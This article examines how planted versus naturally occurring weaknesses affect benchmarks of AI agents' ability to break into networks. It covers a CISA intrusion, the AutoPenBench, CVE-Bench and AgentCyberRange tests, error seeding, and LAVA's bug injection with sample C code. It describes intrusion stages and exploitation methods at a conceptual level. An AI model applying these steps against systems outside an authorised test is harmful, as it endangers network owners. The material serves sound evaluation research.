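# Planted vulnerabilities and naturally occurring weaknesses in tests of AI intrusion ability

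## What separates a planted weakness from a naturally occurring one

A planted weakness is a flaw that a tester has put into a computer system so that another person or a program can try to break in through it. A naturally occurring weakness arises without a tester's help, when a programmer makes a mistake, an administrator chooses a careless setting or puts off an update, or everybody forgets that the machine exists. A weakness is anything an intruder can use, such as a software vulnerability, a poorly protected password or key, or a *misconfiguration*, which is a setting that leaves sound software open to misuse.

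Testers usually measure how well an AI agent can break into networks by building a network, planting weaknesses in it and counting how many the agent exploits. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so that it can act over many steps. The difference between planted and natural weaknesses matters for these tests because the networks people worry about have weaknesses that arose in other ways.

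### The course of an intrusion

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods sorted by the goal each serves. Four of its fifteen goals mark the main stages of a break-in. Reconnaissance is the search for a way in. Initial access gives the intruder a foothold, usually the ability to run commands on one machine as an ordinary user. Privilege escalation raises that user's permissions, with the aim of reaching those of "root", the Linux account that can do anything. Lateral movement takes the intruder from the first machine to others.

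CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one break-in through all of these stages. CISA, the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, attacks organisations at their request, and this one ran critical infrastructure. The team first sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people. One of them ran the malicious files, but a security control stopped them from working. The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing machines and found an old service with a publicly known, unpatched flaw. On the same web server it found a *web shell*, a small page that runs whatever commands a visitor sends it, which gave the team its foothold. The web server's user account could run some commands as root without a password, so the team became root. A shared file system held the home directories of hundreds of users, and the organisation had loosened its protection to accommodate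 several legacy systems, so root on one machine could read all of it. The team took 61 private login keys from the share and within a week had moved to several other Linux servers. About two weeks after getting in, it controlled a Windows domain controller, the machine that manages who may log in where.

Each of those weaknesses had a history inside the organisation. For example, its security staff had already reported the unpatched service, but nobody had fixed it.

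*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, or fixed set of scored tasks, for AI agents, includes a simple task with much the same stages. The agent scans a small network, finds a machine that accepts remote logins, and guesses that the user "student" has the password "password". After logging in, it notices that this user may act as root, does so, and reads a secret text that proves success. Eight steps are enough to complete the task. The researchers made the account weak because the task needed a weakness to exploit.

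### Origin and placement

It helps to ask separately how a weakness came to exist and why it is in this particular environment. A weakness can count as planted on one question and natural on the other, as in two of the six cases below.

| Case | How the flaw arose | Why it is in this environment |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw written for a practice application | On purpose | A tester placed it |
| Bug injected into a real program | On purpose | A tester placed it |
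| Old program version with a known flaw | By accident | A tester placed it |
| Old bug put back into current code | By accident | A tester placed it |
| Misconfiguration set by the tester | On purpose | A tester placed it |
| Weakness left as found in a live network | By accident or carelessness | Neglect |

**Practice applications.** Gioacchini and colleagues built small web pages in PHP whose only purpose is to expose files from outside the folder they are supposed to serve. One version has a naive filter that the agent must get around. Enthusiasts also publish whole *vulnerable-by-design machines* for practice, and *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes several from VulnHub, a public collection of them.

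**Injected bugs.** For *AgentCyberRange* (2026), Liu, Dai and colleagues removed the code that checks file paths from a back-end function in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The hole resembles the one in the practice pages, but the agent has to get into the back end and find the right function before it can try to exploit it. Such a flaw is called an *injected* or *synthetic bug*, as opposed to an *organic bug*, which programmers introduce by accident. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) showed that software can also inject bugs.

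*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 tasks built from CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. One of them, CVE-2024-4223, concerns Tutor LMS, a WordPress plugin. Its programmers had accidentally left out a permission check on several functions, so anybody could add, change or delete data without logging in. Zhu and colleagues deliberately installed an old version with this mistake, whereas a website owner might still have that version because they hadn't updated the plugin.

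Magma is a benchmark for *fuzzers*, programs that find bugs by running software on very many generated inputs. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) explains that Magma's makers start from the published fix for an old bug and work out which of the changed lines closed the hole. One fix may cover several bugs, and one bug may have needed several fixes. They then undo those lines in a recent version of the program, which is called *forward-porting*. They also write a condition that is true when an input triggers the bug, and insert a small probe that records whether the fuzzer reached the spot and whether it met the condition. The bug is genuine, but the program containing it never shipped in that form. Forward-ported bugs also need maintenance, a problem that *In the Magma chamber* (2025) discusses. When Hazimeh and colleagues updated the collection in 2025, code changes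 had made 57 of its 138 bugs inapplicable. They repaired most of these and retired 11.

**Tester-made misconfigurations.** In another AutoPenBench task, every user can write to the file that holds the password records. In a third, a scheduled job wrongly runs with root's permissions. A tester can install software that contains somebody else's programming mistake, but a setting exists only on the machine where somebody made it, so the tester can only imitate somebody else's careless setting. The two questions are therefore nearly the same for misconfigurations.

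*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. It was a *live network*, meaning one in everyday use. They found weaknesses that nobody had planted for the test, including default and weak passwords, outdated server-management software, and a mail server that would send messages for anybody. One old remote-management server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its login page. The professionals gave up on it, but the researchers' own agent got in because it worked from a command line and could tell its tool to ignore the problem. Someone building a test would probably not have thought to plant a server like this.

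Somebody probably made CISA's web shell on purpose and then neglected to remove it, a case the table doesn't cover. The organisation's staff believed it was left over from an earlier programme in which outsiders had tested its systems. If so, a tester put it there, but not as a target, and nobody had prepared it for CISA. Whether a weakness counts as planted therefore depends on the test in question as well as on who made the flaw.

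### What "real vulnerabilities" leaves open

When a test uses an old software version or a forward-ported bug, the flaw began as a programmer's accident, but the test's designers put it there deliberately. Most benchmarks advertised as using real vulnerabilities rely on flaws of this kind. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 "real-world vulnerabilities" from 188 software projects, and Zhu and colleagues use the same phrase for their 40 CVEs. The phrase is fair in that programmers made these mistakes in the ordinary course of work, but it doesn't indicate whether the test environment resembles any network where such a mistake has survived.

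*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests agents on investigating a machine after a break-in, is unusually explicit about what counts as a real vulnerability. It defines real vulnerabilities as disclosed CVEs or configuration flaws "rather than synthetic bugs". This is a definition by origin, though a loose one, since it admits settings that the builders made themselves. The weaknesses are still planted, but the builders chose their ten scenarios to resemble the mix of problems on 372 cloud machines that real attackers had compromised.

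Vulnerabilities described as "real" sometimes include synthetic ones. Liu and colleagues describe their web tasks as containing 110 real vulnerabilities, but their own breakdown shows that 36 of these are synthetic. The other 74 are 18 *zero-days* (vulnerabilities not yet known to the software's maintainers or the public) and 56 *one-days* (publicly disclosed ones).

The term "zero-day" is also used in different ways. In the "zero-day setting" of Zhu and colleagues, the vulnerability is a published CVE whose description the researchers withhold from the agent. The 18 zero-day vulnerabilities in AgentCyberRange were undisclosed, so no agent could have looked them up. They are still planted, because the testers knew about them and set up the programs as targets.

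### Why testers plant, and what it costs them

Testers plant weaknesses mainly to have *ground truth*, their own list of the weaknesses present. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues complained in 2016 that researchers usually judged a bug-finding tool by running it and seeing which bugs it found. That shows which of two tools finds more, but not what share of the bugs each one misses. The test on the university network had the same problem. The ten professionals found 49 valid weaknesses between them, but only one or two people found most of these, so there were presumably others that everyone missed. Lin and colleagues could therefore rank the participants but not say what fraction of the network's weaknesses any of them had found.

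A score based on a list of known flaws leaves out any others an agent finds. Liu and colleagues give credit for a web flaw only if it matches an entry in their reference list. Their agents also found flaws that were not on the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a program for running AI models, that let an attacker write files to the server. This weakness occurred naturally within a purpose-built test, and finding it added nothing to the score.

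Planting also assures the tester that the task is solvable. If an agent fails against a machine with no usable weakness, the tester learns nothing about the agent. Zhu and colleagues therefore reproduced a working attack for every task, which typically took 5 to 24 hours each, and dropped any CVE they could not reproduce. They also dropped flaws that depend on one platform, such as Windows, and flaws in software that is not free and open-source. Gioacchini and colleagues took only CVEs for which Metasploit, a public attack toolkit, already had an exploit. Both selections are therefore limited to flaws that somebody has already shown how to exploit.

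Solvability also means that every target in the test is vulnerable, a problem *PACEbench* (2025) calls the "assumption of guilt". A real intruder does not know whether a given machine has any weakness. Testers can reduce this problem by adding *decoys*, machines or services that are not part of any intended attack path. Liu and colleagues added decoys to their eight *cyber ranges*, isolated networks of machines built for attack exercises, where they make up 113 of the 156 machines.

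Tests also need repeating, because agents are erratic and a single run can mislead. Over three attempts at the web tasks in AgentCyberRange, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 31 different weaknesses but only 17 of them more than once. To separate luck from skill, the tester must start every run from an identical state, which is easy with a range and nearly impossible with a live network. The university repaired the flaws before Lin and colleagues published, so nobody can repeat that experiment, and the researchers left building runnable replicas to future work.

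A network that is reset to the same state before every run has no administrators working on it from week to week. In the CISA exercise, the organisation's staff took the compromised site off the public internet and, over several weeks, reduced the attacking team's access to four machines. Liu and colleagues imitate some of this with a simulated defender in selected ranges.

Finally, testers plant weaknesses to stay within the law and limit damage. Lin and colleagues, who tested agents on weaknesses nobody had planted, needed a university policy that protected participants from legal consequences. A large network scan can overload a service that people depend on, and a careless database attack can destroy records. One researcher therefore watched each agent throughout, ready to stop it, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. The staff also approved actions that the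 defences would normally have blocked, so the test did not show how an unannounced attacker would have fared.

An isolated range avoids most of that trouble, largely because it has no people in it. There is nobody to phish, and Zhu and colleagues had to simulate the victim for attacks that need one. They also gave administrator accounts random passwords to discourage agents from guessing. That makes sense for testing whether an agent can exploit a particular CVE, but it removes a weakness that several of the university's testers used to get in.

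It is difficult to say how much all this reduces realism. In *LAVA*, the slides that accompanied the paper on automatic injection, Leek, Hulin and colleagues (2016) rated accidental bugs as highly realistic but very scarce, artificially generated bugs as less realistic but plentiful, and injected bugs as somewhere in between. They also acknowledged that realism is hard to quantify.

A measured success rate depends on these choices. GPT-5.5 exploited an average of 16.1% of the 110 web flaws on Liu and colleagues' list, all of which experts had selected, installed and checked. The people who run a university's or a power company's network want to know what share of their own network's flaws an AI could exploit, but nobody has a list of those flaws. It remains an open question whether a success rate on planted weaknesses predicts success on a network that nobody prepared.

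## How planting can raise or lower a measured success rate

An agent's success rate can be higher or lower on planted weaknesses than on a live network, because testers who build a network decide how many machines the agent has to search, how many routes lead to its goal and whether anybody tries to stop it. The calculations in this section show how large these effects could be. Their inputs are illustrative, apart from a few figures from named tests. Later sections report what researchers have measured.

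### What makes planted weaknesses easier

A test usually puts many weaknesses in a small number of applications or machines. Liu and colleagues put 110 web flaws in 15 applications, about seven in each. Their ranges average about 20 machines, with about five on an intended attack path. On a live network, an agent may have to examine hundreds of machines before it finds one it can break into.

The search is easy to calculate for an agent that picks machines at random and recognises an exploitable one as soon as it examines it. Suppose a network has N machines, of which k are exploitable. These k machines split the other N − k into k + 1 groups: those the agent would examine before the first exploitable machine, those between one exploitable machine and the next, and those after the last. In a random order all the groups have the same expected size, (N − k)/(k + 1). The agent works through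 one group and then reaches its first exploitable machine, so the expected number of machines it examines is

(N − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(k + 1)

In an illustrative range of 20 machines, 5 of them exploitable, an agent checking machines in random order would need to check an average of 21/6, or 3.5, to find an exploitable one. If 20 machines were exploitable in a network of 8,000, about the size of the university network that Lin and colleagues tested, the average would be 8,001/21, or 381. An agent that gave up after 100 machines there would have only about a 22% chance of finding an exploitable one.

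The difficulty of finding an exploitable machine depends more on the proportion of machines that are exploitable than on the size of the network. If 2,000 of the 8,000 machines were exploitable, the agent would examine only four on average to find one. Agents also don't search at random. If a quick scan ruled out 95% of the machines but none of the 20 exploitable ones, the agent would examine an average of 19 of the remaining 400.

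Guaranteeing that every target can be exploited also raises the measured success rate, because the agent never wastes time by continuing to try. Suppose an agent can break into 60% of exploitable machines. It will score 60% in a test where every machine is exploitable, but only 6% on a network where one in ten is. An agent that reported every machine as vulnerable would make no mistakes in the test, but it would be wrong about 90 of every 100 machines on the network.

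The agent may also recognise a planted weakness by its appearance. A folder might have the word "vulnerable" in its name, or the tester's code might differ in style from the program around it. A web page that does nothing except open whatever file the visitor names is also suspicious. An agent can use such hints without understanding the flaw, and a network that nobody prepared won't contain them. Testers can check for this by changing the names and comments, leaving the flaw as it is, and seeing whether the score falls.

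A related problem is that people who practise on vulnerable-by-design machines often publish how they broke in, and a language model may have been trained on those walkthroughs. Knowing how to exploit a flaw in a widely used program is part of the model's real ability, because it can use that knowledge wherever the flaw turns up. But if the model remembers which file holds the password on a particular practice machine, that knowledge is useless anywhere else.

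Finally, many ranges have no defenders. This matters more when the agent has to search for longer. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a defender notices each time an agent examines a machine. The agent would have a 98% chance of examining four machines undetected, but only a 15% chance of examining 381.

Adding a defender does not guarantee an accurate score. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents defended ranges against other AI agents. How well the defence worked depended on the scenario and the quality of the defender's actions. The attacking agents were also noisier than their instructions called for, which probably made the defenders look better at detecting intruders than they were. A model that attacks noisily in a defended range could therefore score lower than it would if its operators had worked to make it quieter.

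### What makes planted weaknesses harder

A network built for a test may offer only one route to the goal, so the agent has to complete every step on it. If the route has five steps and the agent succeeds at each with probability 0.8, it completes the route with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If the network had three independent routes of this kind, the agent would fail on all three with probability 0.67³, or about 0.30, so it would reach the goal with probability of about 0.70.

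This assumes the three routes are independent. If they all include a step that the agent can't do, the extra routes don't help. Extra options help most when the agent can combine them. With three independent ways to do each of the five steps, it would get past any one step with probability 0.992 and complete all five with probability 0.96. The same skill at individual steps can thus produce a success rate of 0.33 or 0.96, depending on how the network is laid out.

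Live networks often have extra routes in that nobody planned. If the CISA exercise had allowed only phishing, the team that got in through a web server would have scored zero. When testers remove accidental routes, such as guessable passwords, the score measures how well the agent follows the intended route, which may be harder than getting in by any means.

Scoring can also lower the measured success rate. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) discuss how to evaluate agents for *penetration testing* (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Most of them work for Ethiack, a penetration-testing company, so they have a commercial interest in the question. They object that existing benchmarks usually tie success to a predefined goal, such as retrieving a secret text or carrying out one particular attack. An agent may find several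 genuine weaknesses in a complex target without reaching that goal.

Conde and colleagues propose scoring each reported weakness against a list, but they point out that nobody can be sure the list is complete. Suppose the list has ten entries, and an agent reports six of them plus four genuine weaknesses that the testers missed. The agent appears to have found 60% of the weaknesses, and 40% of its reports appear to be false. If experts check the four unmatched reports and add them to the list, the agent has found 10 of 14, or 71%, and none of its reports is false. Conde and colleagues recommend updating the list this way periodically and then rescoring earlier runs.

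The wording of the list can also raise or lower the measured success rate. If an entry describes one way of reaching a weakness in great detail, the scorer may reject a valid report from an agent that reached it differently. If the entry is too vague, the scorer can't distinguish that weakness from others of the same general kind and may credit an agent that found the wrong one.

Leek (2016), in *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth*, explains that each bug injected by LAVA comes with an input that triggers it, while normal inputs are extremely unlikely to do so. This makes sense, because users would soon notice a program that crashed on ordinary files. But injected bugs can be made too hard to trigger. Suppose an injected bug requires four bytes of the input to have one exact value, while an accidental bug is triggered by any file name longer than 255 characters.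 A random guess at the four bytes has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right, while a great many possible file names would trigger the accidental bug.

People who plant bugs by hand can also make them too hard to find. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* that hand-planted faults were harder to detect than real ones. A later section covers related experiments on injected and organic bugs.

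Testers who worry about published walkthroughs may choose flaws disclosed after the model's training ended. Collections of unknown bugs, which Leek hoped automatic injection would provide on demand, would serve the same purpose. New flaws are a good test of whether the agent can work out an attack for itself. But if a live network contains many old flaws, an intruder can use what it remembers about them, so a test with only new flaws may understate how well the agent would do there.

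### Separating the mix from the difficulty

A test score can differ from the success rate on a live network because the test contains a different mix of weakness types, or because weaknesses of the same type are easier or harder in the test. Evaluators can calculate the two effects separately.

For each type, w is its share in the test and v is its share in the live network. The agent's success rate on that type is pL in the test and pE in the live network. The table gives illustrative values.

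| Type of weakness | w: share in test | v: share in live network | pL: success in test | pE: success in live network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Misconfiguration | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Poorly protected password or key | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The test score is the average of the pL values weighted by w:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.68

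The live success rate is the average of the pE values weighted by v:

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32

To split the gap of 0.36, imagine a third score, for a test that has the live network's mix but keeps the test's level of difficulty. This is the sum of v·pL over the three types, which comes to 0.50. Subtracting it from the test score and adding it back gives the general formula:

sum(w·pL) − sum(v·pE) = sum((w − v)·pL) + sum(v·(pL − pE))

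The term with (w − v) is the *mix effect*, here 0.68 − 0.50, or 0.18. It arises because the test has too many software vulnerabilities, the type this agent is best at. The term with (pL − pE) is the *within-type effect*, here 0.50 − 0.32, also 0.18. It arises because each type is easier in the test. The split depends slightly on how the third score is defined. If that score combined the test's mix with the live network's difficulty instead, the mix effect would be 0.17 and the within-type effect 0.19.

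A tester can correct for the mix effect without attacking a live network if someone has surveyed what live networks contain. The tester replaces the weights w with v, which in the example lowers the score from 0.68 to 0.50. This works only if the test includes every important type. For example, a range with no people in it provides no success rate for phishing to reweight. The within-type effect is harder to correct because pE is a success rate on live networks, which the tester doesn't have.

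The two effects can also work in opposite directions. Suppose the live success rates were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, perhaps because live networks offer more routes. The live average would be 0.72, close to the test score of 0.68. The mix effect would still be 0.18, but the within-type effect would be −0.22. These two substantial errors nearly cancel out, so a tester who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the test was realistic.

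### Error seeding

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a way to estimate how many bugs a program contains, which became known as *error seeding*. Someone plants a known number of bugs in the program, and a tester looks for bugs without knowing which were planted. The share of planted bugs the tester finds serves as an estimate of the share of naturally occurring bugs found.

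The estimated total number of organic bugs is nS/s, where S is the number of bugs planted, s is the number of planted bugs found, and n is the number of organic bugs found. If a tester finds 80 of 100 planted bugs and 20 organic ones, the estimated total is 20 × 100/80 = 25, so an estimated five organic bugs are left.

The estimate is right only if planted and organic bugs are equally easy to find. If the tester finds 80% of planted bugs but only 20% of organic ones, the 20 organic bugs found come from a total of 100, and 80 are left. In general, the estimate equals the true total multiplied by the rate at which the tester finds organic bugs and divided by the rate for planted ones, which here gives 100 × 0.2/0.8, or 25. If planted bugs were harder to find than organic ones, the estimate would be too high.

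A tester makes the same assumption by treating an agent's success rate on planted weaknesses as its success rate on natural ones. In the example, the tester would credit the agent with finding 80% of weaknesses when it finds 20% of those that matter.

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, explains the assumption with an imaginary lake containing trout and chub. Wildlife officers tag 1,000 chub and put them back. Anglers later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, so the lake has about 6,000 untagged chub. The anglers' trout catch can be used to estimate the trout population in the same way only if trout are as easy to catch as chub. If the anglers use special bait for chub, the estimate is unjustified. Tuning an agent on practice machines is much like using chub bait, because it may make planted vulnerabilities easier for the agent to exploit than natural ones.

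Biologists can avoid the problem by tagging trout. The chapter points out that software testers can't do the equivalent, because they can't forget a bug once they have found it. A partial solution is to use two testers who don't talk to each other. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report that the Polytechnic Institute of New York prepared for the US Air Force, credits this variant to M. Hyman. The bugs found by one tester serve as the tagged animals, and those the other tester also finds are the recaptures. If one finds 20 bugs, the other finds 25 and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25/6, or about 83. An overlap of 5 would give 100 and an overlap of 4 would give 125, so the estimate is very sensitive to chance when the numbers are small.

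This method needs no planted weaknesses, so in principle it could also estimate how many weaknesses a live network has. But if some bugs are easy for everybody, both testers will find those, and the estimate will be too low because it will in effect count only the easy bugs. The testers may also use different techniques, in which case their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. The ten professionals on the university network found mostly different weaknesses, which could mean that the network had many or that they looked in different places.

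*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports a test of some of the assumptions behind seeding, using 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran on average before it failed. Some planted errors were easy to find and others extremely hard, and the same was true of the programmers' own errors. The researchers took this as support for the idea that the two kinds are roughly equally hard to find.

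But errors of the same type varied a lot in difficulty, contrary to another of the method's assumptions. Occasionally a planted error corrected an existing one. Similarly, installing one weakness on a range might accidentally open or close a route to another machine.

The Air Force report suggests handling uneven difficulty by sorting bugs into categories and doing the calculation separately for each. This is similar to separating weakness types when comparing a test with a live network, and both methods still require planted and organic bugs in the same category to be equally easy to find. The best way to check that is to have the same system look for both kinds in the same software. A later section covers a contest where this happened, held by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

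### Absolute scores and rankings

A test can rank systems correctly even if it gives every one of them the wrong score. If planting exactly doubles the scores of two agents whose true success rates are 40% and 30%, they will score 80% and 60%. The better agent still scores higher, but anyone using these scores to estimate the danger to a network would greatly overestimate it. Andrews and colleagues note that researchers typically run experiments on software testing to find out which of several methods is best, and for that purpose an error that affects all methods equally does little harm.

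Planting can change how systems rank when it helps some more than others. Suppose one agent's success rates on the three types are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, another's are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and these rates are the same in the test and on the live network. With the illustrative mixes from the table, the first agent, which is better at software vulnerabilities, scores higher in the test, 0.64 to 0.52. On the live network, which has more misconfigurations, it scores lower, 0.38 to 0.58. The within-type effect is zero for both agents, so the reversal comes entirely from the mix.

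An incomplete list of weaknesses can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent finds ten listed weaknesses, while another finds eight listed ones and six real ones missing from the list. The first agent scores higher, ten to eight, although the second found 14. The second would also appear to have made six false reports. Conde and colleagues warn that gaps like this can undermine comparisons between systems, which is one of their reasons for revising the list.

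The number of runs can also affect which agent looks better. One agent might find the same five weaknesses in each of three runs, while another finds four in each run but different ones every time. The first has the better average, but the second finds 12 weaknesses in total, compared with five for the first. Conde and colleagues therefore recommend reporting combined results alongside the average for a single run, since organisations test their systems repeatedly and benefit from each new discovery. They also warn that with only a few runs, the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that two agents are equally good.

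The difficulty of planted weaknesses can make a ranking of agents uninformative even without reversing it. If every agent exploits nearly all the weaknesses, or almost none, their scores are too similar to rank them. *Fault-Based Testing* makes a similar point about artificial faults, which are useful only if they change what the program does in a small share of the test cases. A fault that shows up in every test can't be used to judge which set of tests is more thorough.

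Published walkthroughs can also distort comparisons between older and newer models. If a test stays the same for several years while people post solutions to it, newer models may have been trained on more of those solutions than older ones were. Scores would then rise faster than the models' ability to break into unfamiliar networks.

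## How bugs are injected into working programs

A bug-injection tool changes the source code of a working program so that some inputs make it misbehave. The method affects how hard the bugs are to find, and so how much a test that uses them reveals about naturally occurring bugs. Some tools imitate programmers' mistakes more closely than others, and only some prove that an input can trigger each bug.

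Most of these tools add memory errors to programs written in C. A C program sets aside a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, for a piece of data, and the language doesn't stop the program from writing past the end. This error, called a *buffer overflow*, often crashes the program, and an attacker who controls what the program writes can sometimes take it over.

### How LAVA adds a bug

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues built LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition), which to their knowledge was the first fully automatic system for injecting bugs. The toy program below, similar to the example in their paper, reads a small picture file. The function `read4` turns four bytes of the file into a number, and `memcpy` copies a given number of bytes from one place in memory to another.

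```c
void load(unsigned char *file) {
    unsigned kind = read4(file);       // bytes 0-3
    unsigned note = read4(file + 4);   // bytes 4-7
    unsigned size = read4(file + 8);   // bytes 8-11
    char picture[64];
    if (kind != 7) return;
    if (size > 64) return;
    memcpy(picture, file + 12, size);
    show(picture, size);
}
```

If the file is complete, this program is safe, because it rejects any picture larger than its 64-byte buffer.

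LAVA starts by running the program on a sample file inside an emulator, software that imitates a whole computer. It labels each byte of the file and follows the label as the program copies the byte or calculates with it. This technique is called *taint analysis*. In the toy program, the labels would show that `note` is a copy of bytes 4 to 7.

LAVA then looks for bytes that it can change without altering what the program does. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues call these *DUAs*, for dead, uncomplicated and available data. Bytes are dead if few or none of the program's decisions depend on them. They are uncomplicated if the variable holding them is a direct or nearly direct copy of the input, and available if a variable holds them at that point in the program. In the toy program, `kind` and `size` each affect a decision, so changing either could make the function stop early. The bytes in `note`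 are ideal because they affect no decision and go through no calculation.

Next, LAVA needs an *attack point*, a place later in the same run where the program uses memory. In the 2016 version this is always a value that the program passes to a function, such as the destination it gives to `memcpy`. LAVA would change that line of the toy program to:

```c
memcpy(picture + (note == 0x6c617661) * note, file + 12, size);
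```

In C, the comparison in brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For almost every file it is 0, and the program copies the picture to the usual place. But if `note` equals 0x6c617661, which is the letters "lava" as a number, the program tries to write to a location about 1.8 billion bytes past the start of the buffer and crashes.

The chosen bytes are often unavailable at the attack point because one function can't access another's variables. In that case, LAVA inserts a call to a helper function, `lava_set`, to save the bytes while they are available, and a call to `lava_get` to retrieve them at the attack point. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues show this in `file`, a Linux program that identifies file types. LAVA saved the first four bytes of the input in one part of the program and used them to corrupt a function call in another.

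Finally, LAVA compiles the changed program and runs it on the original sample and on a copy with the trigger value in the chosen bytes. The bug counts as valid if the altered copy causes a crash typical of memory errors. None of the original samples caused such a crash.

Many attempts fail at this stage. The researchers tested 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs, and the share that worked ranged from 9.6% in the command-line program `bash` to 53.2% in `readelf`, which displays the structure of program files. About 52% of attempts worked when the bytes had affected fewer than ten decisions, compared with 12% when they had affected a thousand or more. Even so, the researchers estimated that almost 400,000 working bugs could be injected into the four programs using a single sample input for each.

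### Requirements and realism

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues set five requirements for a useful collection of bugs. The bugs must be plentiful and take little effort to produce, occur throughout a program's run, and sit within a realistic flow of data and decisions. Each must come with an input that proves it exists, and only a very small share of possible inputs may trigger it. Effort mattered because an earlier team had spent about six months documenting 14 historical bugs, whereas LAVA could add a new bug to the program `file` in about 15 seconds.

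To assess realism, the researchers recorded how far the program had run when LAVA saved the bytes and when it used them. Until the bytes are saved, the program runs its original code, and a bug-finding tool has to get through that code just as it would for an organic bug. The stretch between saving and use is less natural because LAVA's own code carries the bytes across it. This stretch was very short for a large share of the candidate bugs, which the researchers took as a sign of high realism.

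In other respects the bugs were less realistic. LAVA can place bugs only in code that the sample input reaches, so all the candidates in `readelf` were in 2 of its 12 source files. The bugs were all buffer overflows, and the researchers doubted that the method would ever produce logic errors or flaws in encryption. LAVA's code also contained some accidental bugs. The bug-finding tools found a few of these, and the researchers had to remove them and repeat the runs.

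These measures describe where a bug is, but they don't show whether it is as hard to find as a naturally occurring one. In the toy program, the injected bug is where a programmer might have made a mistake, but no programmer would accidentally write a comparison with "lava".

### The 2% detection rate

To test existing tools, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues made a collection called LAVA-M from four small Linux programs. It has 2,265 bugs, with 28 in `uniq`, 44 in `base64`, 57 in `md5sum` and 2,136 in `who`. They ran two unnamed tools for five hours on each program. One was a fuzzer, and the other used *symbolic execution*, which treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves equations to find values that lead to a particular point in the program. The fuzzer found 16 bugs and the symbolic tool found 27. Two of the bugs were the same, so together the tools found 41, or 1.8% of the bugs in the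 collection.

NYU Tandon's announcement, *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*, reported that "many popular bug finders" detected only 2% of the vulnerabilities, but the experiment tested just two tools. The percentage also depends heavily on the program `who`, which contains 94% of the bugs. The tools found only 0.8% of the bugs in `who`, but 18% of those in the other three programs. Many of the bugs in `who` share an attack point, and the symbolic tool could find only one bug at each. Its score might therefore have been higher if the same bugs had been spread over more attack points.

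The type of trigger also made a large difference. The researchers put another 69 bugs, called LAVA-1, in separate copies of `file`. The fuzzer found none of the 12 bugs that required one exact four-byte value, but it found 79% of those that accepted any of about two million values. The symbolic tool's results did not depend on the range in this way, because solving an equation is no easier when it has more solutions. A tester's choice of range can therefore greatly change how well the fuzzer appears to perform.

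Exact values soon stopped being an obstacle for fuzzers. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reports that relatively simple techniques could find all the LAVA-M bugs. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) describes two techniques that work well on LAVA bugs. A fuzzer can collect the constants in a program and try them as inputs, or it can split a four-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons. If it can tell when each byte is right, splitting reduces the maximum number of guesses from about 4.3 billion to 1,024 (4 × 256).

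In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) ran seven fuzzers on LAVA-M, ten times each for 24 hours. Two of them triggered 936 and 825 different bugs over the ten runs, while none of the other five triggered more than five. The researchers concluded that LAVA-M favours fuzzers that can detect fixed values. A high score on LAVA-M therefore mainly shows that a fuzzer has this ability. They also found that LAVA had added so much to `who` that only 5.3% of the resulting program did its original job.

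### Harder triggers

LAVA's developers responded by making the bugs more complicated. *Adding diversity and realism to LAVA, a vulnerability addition system* (Sridhar, 2018) describes adding fake bugs beside the real ones, and a program that varies source code by rewriting it into equivalent forms. Sridhar also made the path between the chosen bytes and the attack point more complex. In this *data-flow mode*, functions pass the saved bytes to one another as arguments, like ordinary data, so they don't need `lava_set` or `lava_get`.

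Bundt and colleagues then made the trigger depend on three values from the input, x, y and z, and a constant C that differs from bug to bug. Each bug uses one of three conditions:

C(x + y) = z

xy − z = C

(x + 2)(y + 3)(z + 1) = C

If a bug uses the first condition and C is 5, then when x is 2 and y is 3, z must be 25. Exactly one z works for any x and y, so a random guess is as unlikely to succeed as before. But copying the constant 5 into the file no longer helps, because the bug triggers only when three parts of the input have the right relationship. A tool that solves equations could still find a solution easily. Bundt and colleagues found that such changes made LAVA's bugs harder to find, though still easier than organic ones.

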